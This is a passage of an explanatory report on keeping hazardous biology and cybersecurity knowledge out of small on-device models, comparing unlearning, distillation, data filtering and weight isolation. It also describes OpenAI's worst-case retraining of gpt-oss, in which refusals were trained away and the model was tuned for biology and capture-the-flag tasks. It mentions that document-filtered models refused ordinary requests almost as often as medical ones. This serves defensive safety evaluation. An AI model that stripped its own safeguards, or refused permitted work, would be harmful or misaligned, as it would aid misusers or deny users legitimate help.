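More damage makes relearning slower, but repairing the model then takes more compute. In the Korean experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with compute. When Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction, they saw a meaningful improvement only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to judge all of it.

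The result on a real phone-sized model was weaker. With α at 0.25, Gemma-2-2B relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its average score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

How well the student turns out also depends on how cleanly the teacher unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, unlearning with maximum entropy left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. RMU left a teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student was less resistant to relearning. *DUET* (2026) reports that a teacher badly damaged by unlearning passed the damage on to its student, which still failed to forget properly.

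Unlearning the teacher first adds little cost for a company that was already going to distil a student. However, the method is a poor fit for the way some phone models are trained. Apple's 2025 model had finished most of its training before distillation began, and distilling from an unlearned teacher wouldn't necessarily erase what the student had already learned.

Mixing soft labels with ordinary training is also risky, because the student then learns hazardous facts directly from any document that states them. Switch Distillation could be especially unsuitable because it relies on the text wherever the teacher's predictions are uncertain, and a teacher that has unlearned virology by maximum entropy makes uncertain predictions about virology. A developer using either recipe would also need to filter the documents.

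### Suppressing or isolating a subject during training

More recent work acts during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out medical documents and then uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting the removed text. At 113 million parameters, a model trained this way needed 3 times as much medical text to return to the level of an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. At about 1 billion parameters, it needed 20 times as much.

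The damage spread slightly beyond medicine. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers rose by 4.09 for medical questions, 0.59 for biology and 0.16 for general knowledge. Filtering alone raised the biology loss by 0.44, so it caused most of that increase.

Shilov and colleagues instead keep the hazardous documents but let them change only a reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. This method tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter, because the model tends to store even unlabelled hazardous text in the reserved weights. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, measured in compute. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models by moving hazardous knowledge into a few experts that the developer can remove. That would suit a model like Apple's Core Advanced, because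 Apple could leave those experts out of the file it sends to devices.

The studies differ enormously on how much text it takes to restore the missing knowledge:

| Study | Model | Subject | After unlearning | After filtering | With the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1B | medicine | 0.15M tokens (filtered first) | 0.10M | 2.09M |
| Shilov and colleagues | 0.25B | biology | 13M | 85–92M | 92M |
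| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B | hazardous biology | less than a tenth of filtering | resisted up to 305M | – |

A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is too little text to teach a model medicine. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably improves quickly as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. Their unfiltered model was also easy to match, because it had trained on educational web pages and not specifically on such papers. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of Wikipedia articles they tested it on, so matching it meant learning more of the articles' content. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which comes closest to what matters here. Still, a developer shouldn't quote any of these figures as the amount of training an attack takes without saying what the attacker would have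 recovered.

### When soft labels carry what the filter removed

Filtering the student's documents may not be enough if an unfiltered teacher supplies soft labels. Behrens and Zdeborová found that students learned withheld labels this way, both in simple networks and in a language model. For the language model, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to assign 6,000 strings of random numbers to 1,000 random classes, then trained students on its soft labels for part of the list. Students that saw 20%, 50% and 80% of the strings classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the withheld ones correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

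A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher computes z = w · x, where w contains d unknown weights. Each soft label reveals z for one input, which gives the student one equation. With d independent equations, the student can solve for w and compute the teacher's answer to any input, including the withheld examples. When d = 1,600, a teacher can memorise about 3,100 random labels. A student trained on soft labels for 80% of those examples has about 2,500 equations, more than the 1,600 it needs.

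A 3-billion-parameter student can't recover a trillion-parameter teacher in this way, since it has nowhere to put the weights. A partial leak is still possible, but the experiments suggest it needs favourable conditions:

- **Informative small probabilities.** The GPT-2 test used a temperature of 20, which makes small probabilities count for more. In a small transformer at a temperature of 0.1, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher. Setting the smallest values to zero also weakened the leak in simple networks.
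- **Similar models.** Most of the students had the same design as their teachers, and in the GPT-2 test both started from the same pretrained model.
- **Similar data.** The withheld strings were of the same kind as the ones the student saw. Virology and sports reports have much less in common.

Evidence from ordinary text is more reassuring. Borkar and colleagues found that soft labels passed on almost none of the passages that only the teacher would have memorised. Raising the temperature lowered the student's memorisation in their experiment, so the effect of temperature evidently varies with the task. In Lee and colleagues' work, teachers that had been through unlearning still held the unwanted skill in their weights, yet the best of their students relearned it about as slowly as models never trained on it.

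None of these experiments removes a real subject from a student's training text while an unfiltered teacher keeps supplying soft labels. A developer could test this by training two small students on the same filtered documents, one with the teacher's soft labels and one without, and comparing how quickly each later learns the subject.

Training the student on filtered text that the teacher wrote prevents most of this transfer, because the student then sees one token at each position and none of the small probabilities. But the teacher may state a hazardous fact outright, so the developer has to filter its answers as well as its prompts. In the experiment by Borkar and colleagues, training on teacher-written text also passed on more memorised passages than training on soft labels did. Reverse KL, which transferred few facts in the experiments by Tang and Yang, is another option, though not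 a complete safeguard. The safest source of soft labels is a teacher that was itself trained on filtered text. That is realistic for a mid-sized teacher like the one Apple built in 2025, but much less so for Gemini.

### Testing the model as a capable misuser would have it

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used its own reinforcement-learning tools to try to make the 120-billion-parameter version as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

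First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to solve expert problems, including laboratory protocols in which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

In biology, the retrained model improved a good deal, mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, and below human experts at finding errors in protocols. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Without hints, the model failed every simulated network attack, and most of its failures came from poor time management and tool use rather than a lack of security knowledge.

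OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" danger threshold, and OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI found that at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

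Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated competing models and overstated how much gpt-oss added. They also left out the 20-billion-parameter version, which is closest to a phone model.

OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, for which those datasets had not been halved, and found no clear effect on biology scores. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which repeating each fact a tenth as often only halved the amount a model stored. A developer who wants a model not to know a subject therefore has to remove nearly all the text about it.

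Developers haven't consistently followed OpenAI's example since. When Meta assessed its programming model CWM in 2026, the company didn't test malicious retraining, which it plans to explore in future evaluations. Phone makers need such tests as much as publishers of open weights do.

### A 3-billion-parameter summariser

Suppose a phone maker wants a model with 3 billion parameters that only summarises messages, notes and articles. It could sort the abilities like this:

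| Ability | Decision |
|---|---|
| Reading and shortening text in every supported language | keep |
| Copying names, dates and figures correctly | keep |
| Following instructions about length and format | keep |
| Everyday vocabulary of medicine, biology and security | keep |
| Recalling rare facts | no need to train for it |
| Laboratory methods for growing or altering pathogens | filter out |
| Writing code, finding flaws and using a command line | filter out |
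| Long tasks with software tools | leave out of the fine-tuning |

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use biological information in its prompt. This is a weakness of filtering, but it is useful here because the model should be able to summarise an article about bird flu without having stored much virology.

The company would start the student from random weights and train it on filtered documents and on a larger model's summaries of other filtered documents. It would filter those summaries too. If it started from a public model instead, the student would inherit whatever that model had already learned, so filtering would come too late.

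Next come the measurements:

1. **Usefulness.** Test summaries of general, medical and security articles separately, and count invented details, especially in summaries of short articles.
2. **Stored knowledge.** Run the harder WMDP-Bio questions with the guardrails off, both with and without the options.
3. **Worst case.** Remove any refusals, retrain the model on specialist papers, add a search tool and repeat the test. Add practical tests such as finding errors in protocols and taking control of a Linux computer.
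4. **Baseline.** Give open-weight models the same treatment. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B are close in size, while gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B represent what an attacker could run on a good home computer. For models too expensive to retrain, such as GLM-5.2, the published scores provide a minimum.

The comparison that matters is

marginal exposure = student's score after the attack − best open model's score after the same attack

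Here are invented results for the WMDP-Bio questions:

| | As shipped | After retraining | After retraining, with papers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered 3B student | 28% | 41% | 78% |
| Open 4B model | 60% | 66% | 82% |
| Open 31B model | 78% | 81% | 90% |

After retraining, the student is 40 points behind the best open model. Supplying the papers narrows the gap to 12 points, still well outside the sampling error, which is about 3 points per score on a test of 868 questions. On this evidence, a thief would do better to download the 31B model, and the company could ship the student. If the student outscored the open model on any hazardous test, perhaps because the company had trained it heavily on medical papers, the company should filter more strictly or keep that feature on a server.

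An unfiltered 3B summariser would very probably pass the same comparison, so filtering adds little protection today and is mainly a precaution for the future. Small models are improving quickly, and developers of open models may start to filter more thoroughly, which would lower the baseline. For a summariser, a filter that uses about 2% of training compute and removes little that users need seems worthwhile.

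The company also can't recall copies people have already made, and those copies remain available as attacks improve. O'Brien and colleagues note that tests like theirs can only set a lower limit on the worst a model might do. A student that passes by one or two points is therefore not safe to release, even if competing open models are likely to improve as well.

### What users lose

The losses are much greater for a general assistant. The model from which Rathi and Radford had removed medicine answered common health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A filter aimed only at pathogens would remove far less, but one with 44% precision would still remove a lot of legitimate microbiology, and students and nurses would notice the loss before it showed up in most benchmark results.

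Such a model also needs to recognise questions it can't answer. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The token-filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered one, but the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer who removes whole documents may therefore get an assistant that either invents answers or refuses too much.

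Security is harder to filter than biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but much of the skill of breaking into computers is ordinary programming and persistence. The retrained gpt-oss failed mainly because it lacked those general abilities. Removing security texts could leave an assistant unable to explain a software flaw to the person fixing it, while an attacker could still teach the missing material to a model that programs well. A summariser avoids this problem because, unlike a general assistant, it doesn't need to know programming.

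Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt can restore some of the lost usefulness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could give trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge. A phone maker could do the same from a server, so that a doctor's phone fetches the relevant reference when needed. The database would stay on the server, so copying the model would not expose it.
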